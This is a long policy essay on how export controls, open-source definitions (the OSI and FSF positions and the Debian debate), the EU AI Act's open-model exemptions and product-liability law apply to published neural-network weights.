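BIS did not apply the rule to published weights, following its general practice of leaving most freely available technology and software outside export control. A physicist can post a paper online, and a programmer can post source code, without a licence, even if emailing the same material privately to a foreign company would require one.

The exclusion has two justifications. Once information is public, a foreign government can obtain it without the exporter's help, so a licence requirement would burden the exporter without protecting anyone. The exclusion also keeps export officials from censoring science. In the 1990s, the government denied encryption software much of the exclusion's protection, so Bernstein and Junger sued.

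Excluding a published paper from export controls does relatively little harm to security because a reader would still have to repeat the training, whereas published weights give the reader the capability itself. Published source code for ordinary software can do this too, since anyone can compile it, so the exclusion has never covered only ideas. But the government does not regard most published programs as a threat to national security. It did regard encryption software as a threat, and that software lost the exclusion because publishing it hands over a working capability.

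The exclusion of published weights is arguably a loophole. BIS justified the control partly by saying that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", which is equally true of published weights. Under the rule, an American company needed a licence to send a controlled model to a hospital in Switzerland, which was not among the 18 exempt countries, but it needed none to post the same file online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download it.

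According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed the 10²⁶ threshold. One developer's decision to publish could therefore release its competitors' models from control. If a company had published a model stronger than all but two of the closed ones, the rule would have controlled the weights of only those two.

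The usual reply is that nobody can undo the publication of weights. Copies are on computers all over the world, so requiring a licence for each further transfer would stop a university in Ohio from sharing the file with a colleague in Toronto but would not keep it from a hostile government. The exemption for weaker closed models follows the same logic, since restricting a model does little good when a better one is free to download.

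This reply is convincing for weights that are already public, but it does not explain why a developer should be free to publish controlled weights for the first time. If nobody can recall a file, that is a reason to review it before release, the only time when review is useful. BIS never had to decide directly whether to allow first publication, because the exclusion treated the act of publishing and its result alike.

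Still, BIS had reasons not to require a licence for first publication. Such a requirement would have invited the constitutional challenge that the 2024 comment predicted, with an uncertain result. BIS also wanted controls that addressed "only the starkest risks", and it cited the report that followed the 2024 consultation in support of its practice. The loophole may therefore have been a deliberate choice, made partly for the sake of open research. But it seriously weakened a rule meant to keep the most capable weights in secure places, and this was easy to overlook because the exclusion had been written for papers and ordinary code.

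### The rule's withdrawal

Nobody ever had to comply with the control on weights, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule, two days before exporters had to follow its main parts. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the administration calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The administration objected to the system as a whole and its effect on American business, not to the treatment of published weights.

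The text stayed in the federal regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. The rescission also deletes the classification 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The error in the exclusion therefore did no direct harm, although a future drafter could easily repeat it.

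### The June 2026 letter

Between the announcement and the formal rescission, the government controlled two models by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that a licence was required before any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, could receive its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

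The letter went much further than 4E091. The Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights but expressly did not control access through an API. The letter appears to have treated the model itself as the controlled item and its use through an API as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify which other item the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, as the definition of technology requires. The definition in the export regulations has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone used it for this kind of system, so the word alone gives officials no legal authority over these models.

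Treating access as an export also broke with the department's own practice. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long treated letting someone abroad download software as an export, but not letting them use it on an American server without receiving the code. This distinction suits neural networks in one important way, because a person who sends questions to a model gets no copy of the weights and loses access when the provider closes the account.

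The analogy with remotely used software suits AI models less well where the danger lies in their answers. Someone who uses an accounting program remotely gets accounts back, but someone who asked Mythos 5 for a working attack might get what the government wanted to keep from them. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS meant to address these dangerous outputs and not to claim power over AI models in general. On that reading, the government had a real concern but chose an awkward legal category for it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything by answering a foreign user's prompt. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

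An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's statutory powers. The dispute soon became much less urgent, because the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

As of early December 2026, the United States has no export classification for weights. The November rule covers chips and the computing power that foreign data centres supply to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, so it affects who can train a large model but not who can download one. The department can still send letters like the one to Anthropic, but these apply only to items subject to the export regulations, which generally exclude published technology and software. A developer receiving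 such a letter could therefore argue that the rules let it publish its weights even though they forbid it to give them to a particular foreign customer.

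## What is the preferred form for modifying a neural network?

Developers that publish their weights often call their models open source, as Meta does with Llama. Open-source software has to come with its source code, so the claim is accurate only if the developer has published whatever counts as the source code of a model. The usual test comes from the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose version 3 defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as "any non-source form of a work".

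This definition depends on what people choose to work with when they want to change something, and it does not mention programming languages. A company cannot satisfy it by handing over source code in which a tool has replaced every variable name with random letters, because the company's own programmers would not work on that version. The purpose is to give recipients the same ability to change a program as its author has. If the author can fix a bug by editing a line and recompiling, anyone who receives the program can do the same.

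An ordinary program has one preferred form for modification. Its author and any other programmer would edit the same source files to reword a menu, close a security hole or remove a feature. The phrase "the preferred form" implies that there is only one, but the best starting point for modifying a neural network depends on the change.

### Three changes to one model

The model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, costs nearly $12 million to rebuild. Its developer has the data, the training code, the finished weights and several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

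Suppose a theatre wants the model to write in Sondheim's style. An engineer collects 500 lyrics, about 200,000 tokens, and trains the model on them five times. This million tokens of training takes about one fifteen-millionth of the computation of the original run. Even the developer, who has all the original data and code, would do it this way, without using the original data. The engineer might prefer to start from the base model rather than the finished chatbot, whose later training gave it its own style, but either way the preferred form is a set of weights.

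Suppose a company discovers that its internal documents were in a model's training data and wants them removed. Unlearning methods often leave recoverable traces, so an engineer has to find the documents in the data, delete them and run the training code again, perhaps from a checkpoint saved before they were used in training. The preferred form for this change is therefore the data and the training code. A list of sources is enough only if every document came from one website, which the engineer can exclude. Finding copies posted on other sites requires searching the text itself.

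The last change is the hardest. The model rates job applicants lower if their names are common in one region, and nobody knows why. The cause may be the web pages in the first stage of training, a filter that threw out most pages in the region's dialect, or the people who chose the better of two sample answers. To find the cause, the engineer would run the same applications through each checkpoint. If the base model treats the names equally and the gap appears after the stage that uses the sample answers, the engineer can correct those answers and repeat only the later stages. For Olmo 3, all the stages after the base model took about nine of the 56 days. If the base model already has the gap, the engineer must search the data and the filtering code.

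Without the data, the code or the checkpoints, the engineer could still fine-tune the finished model on balanced examples. That might close the gap for job applications but not for loans, and because the engineer wouldn't know what caused the bias, they would have no good way of knowing where else to look for it. The preferred form for correcting an unexplained bias is therefore all three together.

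The GPL also doesn't specify whose preference counts. A hobbyist who cannot spend $12 million would modify the weights in all three cases. But the test is meant to let the recipient do whatever the author can, which favours the developer's preference, and developers change their data and retrain when they make a new version.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It keeps the GPL's phrase, but instead of a single form it requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where all the data came from, how the developer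 selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get any that are public or for sale. The definition does not require the developer to release the data.

This standard requires much more than publishing weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Five passed, including an earlier OLMo and Google's T5. Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. Meta's description of Llama as open source therefore conflicts with the definition set by the organisation that looks after the term.

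An outsider with a release that meets the OSI's definition could teach the model a new style. They could also remove the company's documents if they could reassemble the data and afford the retraining. The release may not be enough to address the unexplained bias, because the definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what the released parameters "might include".

The OSI mainly argues that training data are not source code. It contrasts AI systems with the Linux kernel, which people wrote, developers can read, and anyone can rebuild reliably from its source. A language model acquires its abilities in training, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process exactly. These differences in how a model is made are real, but the preferred-form test concerns how people modify it.

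The OSI has better evidence on that point. Its volunteers judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than the data did. The OSI therefore requires the training code, although its software definition never required a compiler. Programmers can replace one standard compiler with another, but each developer has its own training code. The volunteers' answer depends on which modifications they had in mind, though, and someone thinking mainly of new styles and skills would naturally rank the data low.

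The OSI's two documents also differ slightly. The answers page says that developers must share any data they legally can, and includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, while the definition requires only a listing. If the answers page is right, data are part of the preferred form, and the OSI excuses developers from publishing some of them for legal reasons.

The GPL requires the form of a program that its author edits, and a description from which others could make something similar does not meet that requirement. A detailed enough specification would let a skilled programmer write a substantially equivalent word processor, but nobody would accept the specification as the word processor's source code. All Things Open, a site about open-source technology, is therefore wrong to call data information the same approach that Richard Stallman took in the GPL.

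### Critics who treat the data as the source

The OSI's critics argued their case on its discussion forum while it was drafting the definition. In *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, one participant compares fine-tuning to changing a browser's settings, and another compares it to editing a compiled program byte by byte. The second comparison is unfair because model developers routinely fine-tune their own models, and for many purposes it works well, whereas software companies do not edit their own products byte by byte.

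The critics' stronger argument is that developers keep changing the data while they build a model, so any honest account of the preferred form must include the data. Developers filter the data, remove duplicates, train several versions and compare the results. A participant in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* adds that for many models most of the work goes into collecting and curating a dataset, and that outsiders who cannot see it have no natural way to contribute.

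The first thread also contains a poll that asked for the "preferred form" in which a practitioner would modify a model. Of the 15 respondents, 13 chose the data and two chose the weights. The poll offered only those two answers, so nobody could choose both or say that it depends on the change. Because the respondents were people following an argument on one forum, the poll shows that others there agreed with the critics but provides little evidence about engineers in general.

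A defender of the OSI's position replies in *Training data access* that a trained model is not even analogous to binary code, because the computer performs the same fully defined operations whether or not anyone knows the training data. That is true, but a binary's instructions are also fully defined, and its users still want the source code.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, sides with the critics. FOSS Force (2025), a news site, quotes the FSF's view that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data and the scripts that process them respect the users' freedoms. In slides from the same year, the FSF says that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further, so weights alone would not be enough. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the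 FSF repeated the demand in April 2026, objecting that responsible-AI licences restrict use and do not require developers to provide complete training inputs, training settings, the trained model or the source code.

### Debian's unfinished decision

Debian, a volunteer project that assembles thousands of free programs into an operating system, has to answer this question in practice. Its Free Software Guidelines require source code for everything in the main section of its archive, so the project has to decide whether a file of weights may go in.

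Debian had been shipping such files for years without settling the question. *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)* (Pappacoda, 2025) gives the example of gnubg, a backgammon program that has been in Debian since 2001 and comes with neural-network weights. Nobody objected for more than 20 years. Russ Allbery, a former maintainer of the package, admitted he had not given it much thought, and in LWN's *Distributions quote of the week* (2025) he wondered whether Debian had been "ethical hypocrites all along".

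In April 2025 Mo Zhou, another developer, proposed a general resolution, a vote of Debian's members. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), his Proposal A would have kept a model out of the main section if its developer had not released the original training data and training program, even if the weights had a free licence. Eight developers seconded it. In an account that Debian also published, Zhou wrote that almost no useful existing model could enter the main section under this rule. He thought that users could live with this, since they already download models from elsewhere, and that it would spare Debian's mirror sites from files of ten gigabytes or more.

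Three developers drafted alternatives. Sam Hartman's, *A Model Can Be a Preferred form of Modification* (2025), stays closest to the purpose of the GPL. Under his proposal, the training data would qualify, as would a base model together with the data used to fine-tune it. In some cases a model with tools for further training would also qualify, provided that the developer modifies the model that way too. No form would qualify if the developer kept a better one private. The preferred form can therefore differ from model to model, which suits neural networks, but Debian would have to find out how each developer works.

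Mahinovs (2025) adapted the OSI's idea in *Training data is not source code*, arguing that the real source is the training data information and that the data are only an "intermediate build artifact", like a file a compiler produces while building a program. This analogy fits poorly when the data come from the web. Rerunning a build produces the same intermediate file, but a script that collected a trillion words in 2024 will collect different ones in 2026, because pages change and disappear. Mahinovs also argued that a binary is legally a derived work of its source, while a model has no such clear relationship to its data. Even if he is right, this point about copyright does not settle which form people prefer to modify. He usefully added that if retraining is prohibitively expensive, the developer must provide a practical way to modify the trained model directly.

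Thorsten Glaser took the strictest line in his *Counter-Proposal* (2025), which compared generative AI to a compiler, or to lossy compression followed by decompression. For a model to enter Debian's main section, all the works used in training would have to be available, auditable and freely licensed, and Debian would have to be able to retrain the model and get the same result. Glaser knew that exact repetition was too much to ask, so he would have accepted a model that experts judged to be "effectively identical". Experts can check whether two builds of a compiled program do the same thing, but there is no agreed way to judge whether two large networks from separate training runs, which normally differ in their weights and in some of their answers, are effectively identical.

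No vote took place. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou explained that his opponents had had too little time to prepare alternatives, and that voters did not know which packages the resolution would remove. He planned to search the whole archive for files that might contain weights, and to plant a backdoor in a small network using a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. He wanted to see how people would repair the network by editing its weights, if the weights really were the preferred form for modifying it. Hartman's option had too few seconders, and he also withdrew it on 8 May, saying in *Withdrawing my option* (2025) that he was sorry the community had not been ready.

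The question was still open when Pappacoda gave his talk that November. Glaser raised his counter-proposal again in February 2026, during a debate about whether contributors may use AI tools. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that the debate ended in August, when members voted for an option that neither endorses nor prohibits such tools and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. The resolution does not settle whether a model in the archive needs its training data, and Debian has not voted on that since.

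### When the law forbids publishing the data

The best argument for data information is that developers often cannot legally publish their data. The OSI wants open-source AI to exist in medicine, where privacy law protects patients' records. Copyright exceptions may let a developer train on a text without letting anyone redistribute it. A work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The OSI argues that if open-source models could use only freely licensed data, they would occupy a tiny niche while proprietary developers trained on everything.

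The critics reply that a legal obstacle to disclosure does not change what counts as the source. Suppose a programmer builds an accounting program around a component supplied under a secrecy agreement. The programmer may have good reasons to withhold the component's source code, but they do not turn the binary into source code. Under the GPL, anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal duty may not distribute the work at all.

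Allbery applies the same reasoning to a network that recognises cats. He thinks that training it on other people's photographs is probably fair use, but that if nobody may redistribute the labelled photographs, the network has no source and is a form of proprietary software. The FSF would likewise call a medical diagnostic system with secret training data nonfree, but FOSS Force quotes it as saying that using one could be "ethically excusable" if the job is vital.

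The critics are right about the definition. Privacy law is a reason to want an exception, but it has no bearing on which form an engineer would choose to modify. The OSI nearly concedes this on its answers page, which counts data as part of the preferred form wherever developers can legally share it.

Hartman has the better objection, which concerns the purpose of the "free" label. In a message to Debian's mailing list, he uses the example of a spam filter. He argues that the filter needs to learn from real spam to work well, and spammers will never license their messages to the people trying to block them. In the past, a program was nonfree because its owner chose not to free it. Under the strict rule, an entire kind of useful program could never be free, however committed its author was to software freedom. Hartman wrote that if a spam filter cannot be free software, "then software freedom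 is wrong." A filter could be trained only on freely licensed messages, but he expected it to work much less well.

The table applies each position to a diagnostic model that a hospital trained on confidential patient records.

| Position | What the developer must make available | The hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative | Weights, code and data information | Open source, if the hospital describes the records in detail |
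| Free Software Foundation | Weights, code and all the training data | Nonfree, though using it may be excusable |
| Proposal A | The original training data and training program | Not allowed in Debian's main section |
| Hartman | The form that the developer itself uses to make changes | Allowed only if the hospital changes the model by further training and keeps no better form private |
| Mahinovs | Training data information, and a way to modify the model directly if retraining is impractical | Allowed |
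| Glaser | All training works, freely licensed, and a repeatable training process | Not allowed in Debian's main section |

The legal obstacle is also smaller than it looks, because developers can publish data without granting a free licence to them. The Olmo developers published their training data, but could not have given a free licence to every web page in them. A participant in *The Missing Third Leg*, another thread on the OSI's forum, proposed on similar grounds that developers should have to make the data accessible but need not license them openly. Many language models would qualify under this rule, though the hospital's would not. Small models can meet even the strict standard. Wise (2024), in *Debian & libre machine learning models?*, reported that the training code and data of RNNoise, which removes background noise from speech, were available under free licences.

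Some legal obstacles also affect the developer. If the hospital had to destroy the records after training, it could not go back to them either. Everyone would then be on an equal footing, which is the GPL's purpose, and the weights would be the best form that anyone has. Allbery would still say that the model lacks source, because he thinks source code should do more than put the recipient on an equal footing with the author.

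### Change and study

Allbery wants source code to let people see how software came to be as it is, as well as change it. He accepts that weights are enough for some modifications, but nobody can read from them how the developer labelled the data or what choices went into the model. He also worries that a company could train a model to favour its own products. Free software has always permitted that kind of advertising, provided that anyone may find it and remove it. People who have the training data can at least search for the cause. Zhou planned a backdoor to make the same point.

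The GPL never had to separate modifying software from studying it, because programmers edit the same source code that auditors read. A licence that secured access for modification therefore secured it for study too. With neural networks, the two purposes require different materials. Weights are an excellent starting point for teaching a model a new style, but reading them explains very little about how the model behaves. Training data are of no use to the theatre's engineer but essential to someone asking why the model marks down certain names. Pappacoda quotes one correspondent's example of a model that found an unknown marker for cancer, which researchers could check only because they had the dataset.

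This explains much of the disagreement. The OSI accepts that data matter for studying a model, and leaves them out of the preferred form because practitioners do not necessarily need them to modify one. But its definition also makes that form a precondition for all four of its freedoms (to use, study, modify and share), so it relies on components chosen for modification to support study as well. Its critics often make the opposite mistake and treat the data as the only real source, even for changes that every engineer would make by adjusting the weights.

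A rule could set separate requirements for changing a model and for studying it. For change, it would require the weights (including the base model), the code and the main checkpoints, none of which raises the privacy problem as directly as publishing the records would. For study, it would require access to the data, though not necessarily a public copy. An independent auditor could examine the records on the hospital's own computers. That would not satisfy the FSF, because ordinary users still could not retrain the model, but it would address part of Allbery's concern about hidden tampering.

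Under the licences now in use, the ambiguity matters mostly when someone has released weights under the GPL. If the training data are the source, anyone who redistributes the weights must also supply the data, and cannot lawfully redistribute the weights if the developer never released the data. If the weights are the source, distributing them is enough. Both cases assume that copyright protects the weights, because the GPL relies on copyright. Permissive licences such as Apache-2.0, which are far more common for models, do not require anyone to provide source code, so for most open-weight models the preferred-form test determines only whether they qualify as "open source". Open-source status can relieve a developer of some legal duties under the EU AI Act, which applies its own criteria for that status.

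## Open-source exemptions applied to models

Lawmakers often exempt open-source developers from duties they impose on companies that sell closed programs. The EU's AI Act extends this approach to neural networks, so a developer who publishes weights on sufficiently open terms can skip some of the paperwork required of other developers.

Regulators have good reasons to be lenient with open-source software. The source code discloses most of what they would otherwise ask the author to document. Many people can look for faults in it and fix them. The authors are often unpaid and might stop publishing if it brought them paperwork or lawsuits. These reasons apply less well to open-weight models, and how much less depends on what the developer publishes and why.

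### Many eyes on the weights

Programmers like to claim that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. In practice, one user reports a crash, another traces it to a line of code, and someone submits a corrected version, known as a pull request. The project's maintainers check it and merge it into the copy that everybody uses. Companies contribute too. Nobel and colleagues' 2024 essay gives the example of Intel and AMD, which regularly improve the parts of Linux that support their own chips and so help other Linux users.

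The saying is not always true even of software. A serious flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, went unnoticed for about two years until researchers reported it in 2014.

Public scrutiny of an open-weight model helps most with finding faults. Outsiders can test the model as often as they like, without the developer's permission, and can study its activations. Tracing a fault to its cause is harder. If a model overuses the word "delve", for instance, outsiders may guess that the training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they cannot check this without the data.

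Nobel and colleagues argue that pull requests are impossible for an open-weight model, because nobody can predict the effect of a change without experimenting with the training data. This is slightly too strong, since an outsider can fine-tune the model to correct a fault, test the result and give the developer the training examples it used. But the developer cannot review a million altered weights the way a maintainer reviews a changed line of code, and the outsider may have to repeat the work when the developer releases its next model.

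Openness also helps people who want to misuse a model, though according to the essay, keeping the data secret may make it harder for them to build something more dangerous from the model.

### Who the authors are

Many open-source developers are now paid for their work. In their 2026 article, Nobel and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 48.7% of contributors said their employer paid them to contribute. Companies also have commercial reasons to give software away. Google released its Android operating system openly, which attracted app developers and customers without making it much easier to compete with Google.

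The article attributes similar motives to Meta's release of Llama. Free weights encourage outside developers to build tools around Llama, which could make it an industry standard. They also undercut rivals such as OpenAI that charge for access, and help Meta recruit researchers who want to discuss their work in public.

The picture of the unpaid author is even less accurate for models because training is expensive. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start at roughly 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and the exemption ends at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the Act presumes a systemic risk. Based on the processor-hours reported for the larger Olmo 3 model and a price of $2 per hour, 10²³ FLOP costs about $185,000 and 10²⁵ FLOP about $18.5 million. A hobbyist who spends less than $185,000 on training a model would usually have no such duties to be exempted from. The exemption mainly benefits companies,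 universities and non-profits that can pay for a training run costing between those two amounts.

### What the AI Act excuses

The Act treats AI systems and the models inside them separately. Article 2 exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the Article 50 rules, such as those on labelling deepfakes. Articles 53 and 54 contain the exemption for general-purpose AI models. A developer qualifies if its licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage.

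| Duty | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model | No | Yes |

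Recital 102 gives the value of open models for research and innovation as one reason for the exemption. It also presumes that a model ensures "high levels of transparency and openness" if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This presumption resembles the argument that source code makes documentation unnecessary. One can test it by comparing the documentation with the release.

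According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the documentation for authorities covers the architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Article 53 also requires the results of the developer's evaluations. Anyone with the published files can see the architecture and run their own evaluations, but they cannot work out how the developer trained the model, which tests it failed before release, or how much electricity the training used.

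Exempt developers do not have to document training compute, an especially awkward omission because the exemption depends on it. Suppose two companies each publish a model with 70 billion weights and the same architecture. One trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and is exempt. The other used 30 trillion tokens and about 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes a systemic risk and the company loses the exemption. The two files are the same size, and neither contains the number of training tokens.

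The Act provides some protection against this. A provider that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and every provider must cooperate with the Commission's inquiries. But if a provider miscounts or does not notify the Commission, the Commission cannot detect this from the published weights.

Recital 104 acknowledges that weights reveal little about the training data, so the Act still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of that data for open models. The Act avoids the software analogy here, but follows it more closely on the training process and test results, for which it requires no substitute document from open models.

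The lack of these documents may affect companies that build on a model more than it affects the authorities. For example, a company might use an exempt model in a tool for screening job applicants, which is a high-risk system with extensive duties of its own. To find out why the tool marks down certain names, the company may need to know what kinds of data went into the model, where they came from and how they were selected. The developer of a closed model would have to provide this information, but the exempt developer does not.

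Article 25 of the Act might also help, because it requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and assistance they will provide. Recital 89 spares open-source suppliers this kind of duty, except when they supply general-purpose models. But a company that downloads a model file under a standard licence normally has no other agreement with the developer.

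Models with systemic risk lose the exemption because publishing their weights does not make them safe. The exemption assumes that openness can replace some documents, but the extra duties on these models concern harm to the public. One of these duties, protecting the model from theft, makes sense only before release, because afterward anyone can download the weights.

### How the Commission reads the conditions

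The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when it considers a model open enough. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, though they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations for general-purpose models, including by fines (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

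Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, prohibits redistribution, or requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Nor does it qualify if it requires further permission once a product reaches a certain number of users. Llama 3.2's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the model would not qualify on this reading, even though Meta calls it open source. A licence may require credit to the author or distribution on the same terms, so a copyleft licence can qualify.

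The Commission departs from software practice by accepting licence terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. The Free Software Foundation rejects any such restriction. The Commission's test may be hard to apply to licences such as Stable Diffusion's Open RAIL-M. That licence's ban on harassment probably passes, but its ban on giving medical advice may be disproportionate because it covers harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

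The guidelines also define free and open-source licensing as a form of licensing that "makes use of copyright" to spread a model widely. This is true of software licences, but copyright may not cover weights. If it does not, anyone is free to use weights that a developer posts without terms, yet the developer does not qualify for the exemption because it has granted no licence. The problem is minor in practice, since a developer can easily attach an Apache licence.

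A developer must also not earn money from access to the model. The Commission applies this rule to developers who charge commercial users while letting academics use the model for free, sell support without which the model does not work, or host it only on a paid website or one with advertisements. Requiring users' personal data generally breaks the rule too, unless the developer needs the data only for security. Developers can still make money from optional services, including premium versions, as long as the model itself remains free.

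The published information has to be clear enough for people to use and modify the model. At a minimum, it must describe the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. The guidelines do not require the training data or the training code, so the test is much weaker than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### Two releases compared

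Suppose a company publishes a 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, along with its architecture and a usage guide, under Apache-2.0, but keeps the data and training code secret. Another company trains a model of the same size on the same number of tokens and publishes everything, including the data, code and checkpoints. Its licence permits only non-commercial research because the company wants to sell commercial licences later.

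| | Weights only, Apache-2.0 | Weights, data and code, research use only |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can search the training data | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can repeat the training | No | Yes, if they can pay for it |
| Other companies can build products on the model | Yes | No |
| The licence meets the Commission's conditions | Yes | No |
| Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | Not required | Required |
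| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Not required | Required |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required |

Of the two companies, the one that disclosed less is exempt. If they swapped licences, they would also swap duties, although nobody would know any more or less about either model.

This result makes sense if the exemption is meant to encourage innovation, because a start-up can build a product on the Apache model but not on the research-only one. The result makes little sense if the exemption is meant to avoid asking for information that is already public, the other reason given in recital 102. Publishing source code serves both purposes, but publishing weights mainly serves the first.

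The developer of the fully disclosed model could take most of the documentation from what it had already published, so the burden would be smaller than it looks. A university that released the same model might have no obligations, because the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

### What changed in 2026

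In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation meant to simplify its rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts and shows that the conditions for exempting open models did not change.

The amendments did add to the practices that even open-source systems must avoid. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new prohibitions, effective 2 December, on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if it markets a system intended for either purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

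The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sensibly account for the fact that nobody can recall published weights. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the recitals give "open-source releases" as an example. A company that runs its model on a website can follow up reports of misuse and block accounts, and the recitals suggest such monitoring only for providers that keep control of the system. California's vetoed SB 1047 made no such allowance.

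The provider must account for users who get around its safeguards "without significant technical modification", but it is unclear whether fine-tuning that costs less than $200 counts as significant. Another difficulty is that the prohibitions apply to systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The prohibitions may therefore not cover a developer who uploads only the weights of an image generator, but they do cover a person who adds a simple web page to the same weights.

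### Is a weights file a product?

Liability law makes a similar distinction between information and working software. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injury or damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. It expressly treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not apply to liability, so a model that is exempt under the AI Act may still be a product under the directive.

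The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its author develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. It also does not treat source code as a product. The Commission described source code as "pure information" in its 2022 proposal, and a recital of the final text groups "mere source code" with media files and e-books. The Directive has no rule for a weights file on its own, so a court would have to decide which category it most resembles.

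The argument that weights are information starts from the fact that they do nothing until inference code loads them, much as source code does nothing until someone compiles it. A second argument is that weights are a model's source code, because developers modify models by fine-tuning them. If a court accepted both arguments, even a company that published weights for profit could escape liability.

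Source code and e-books are information because people read them. A bad recipe in an e-book harms only a reader who follows it, whereas faulty weights in a medical app can produce a wrong diagnosis without anyone reading them. The Directive already treats a digital manufacturing file, such as a template for a 3D printer, as a product because it controls the machine that makes the object. Weights similarly determine a program's output. They could also count as a component, which the Directive defines to include intangible items. Both comparisons fit weights better than the one with source code.

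Suppose a company uses an open-weight model in an app that triages emergency patients, and a fault in the weights leads the app to send a seriously ill patient home. The company is liable for its app, whoever published the weights. A university that published them without a commercial purpose is probably outside the Directive. A business that published them to sell services around the model may have acted commercially and could be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless the court treats weights as mere information.

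Holding a company liable for the open-source components it builds into its products works well for ordinary software, because the company can read the code before using it and repair any fault it finds. With weights, the company can test the model but often cannot find the cause of a fault, and the AI Act excuses developers of exempt models from supplying documentation that might help. The company would then be liable for a component that it cannot properly inspect or confidently repair. This is still a prediction, because the Directive does not yet apply.

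### Open-washing

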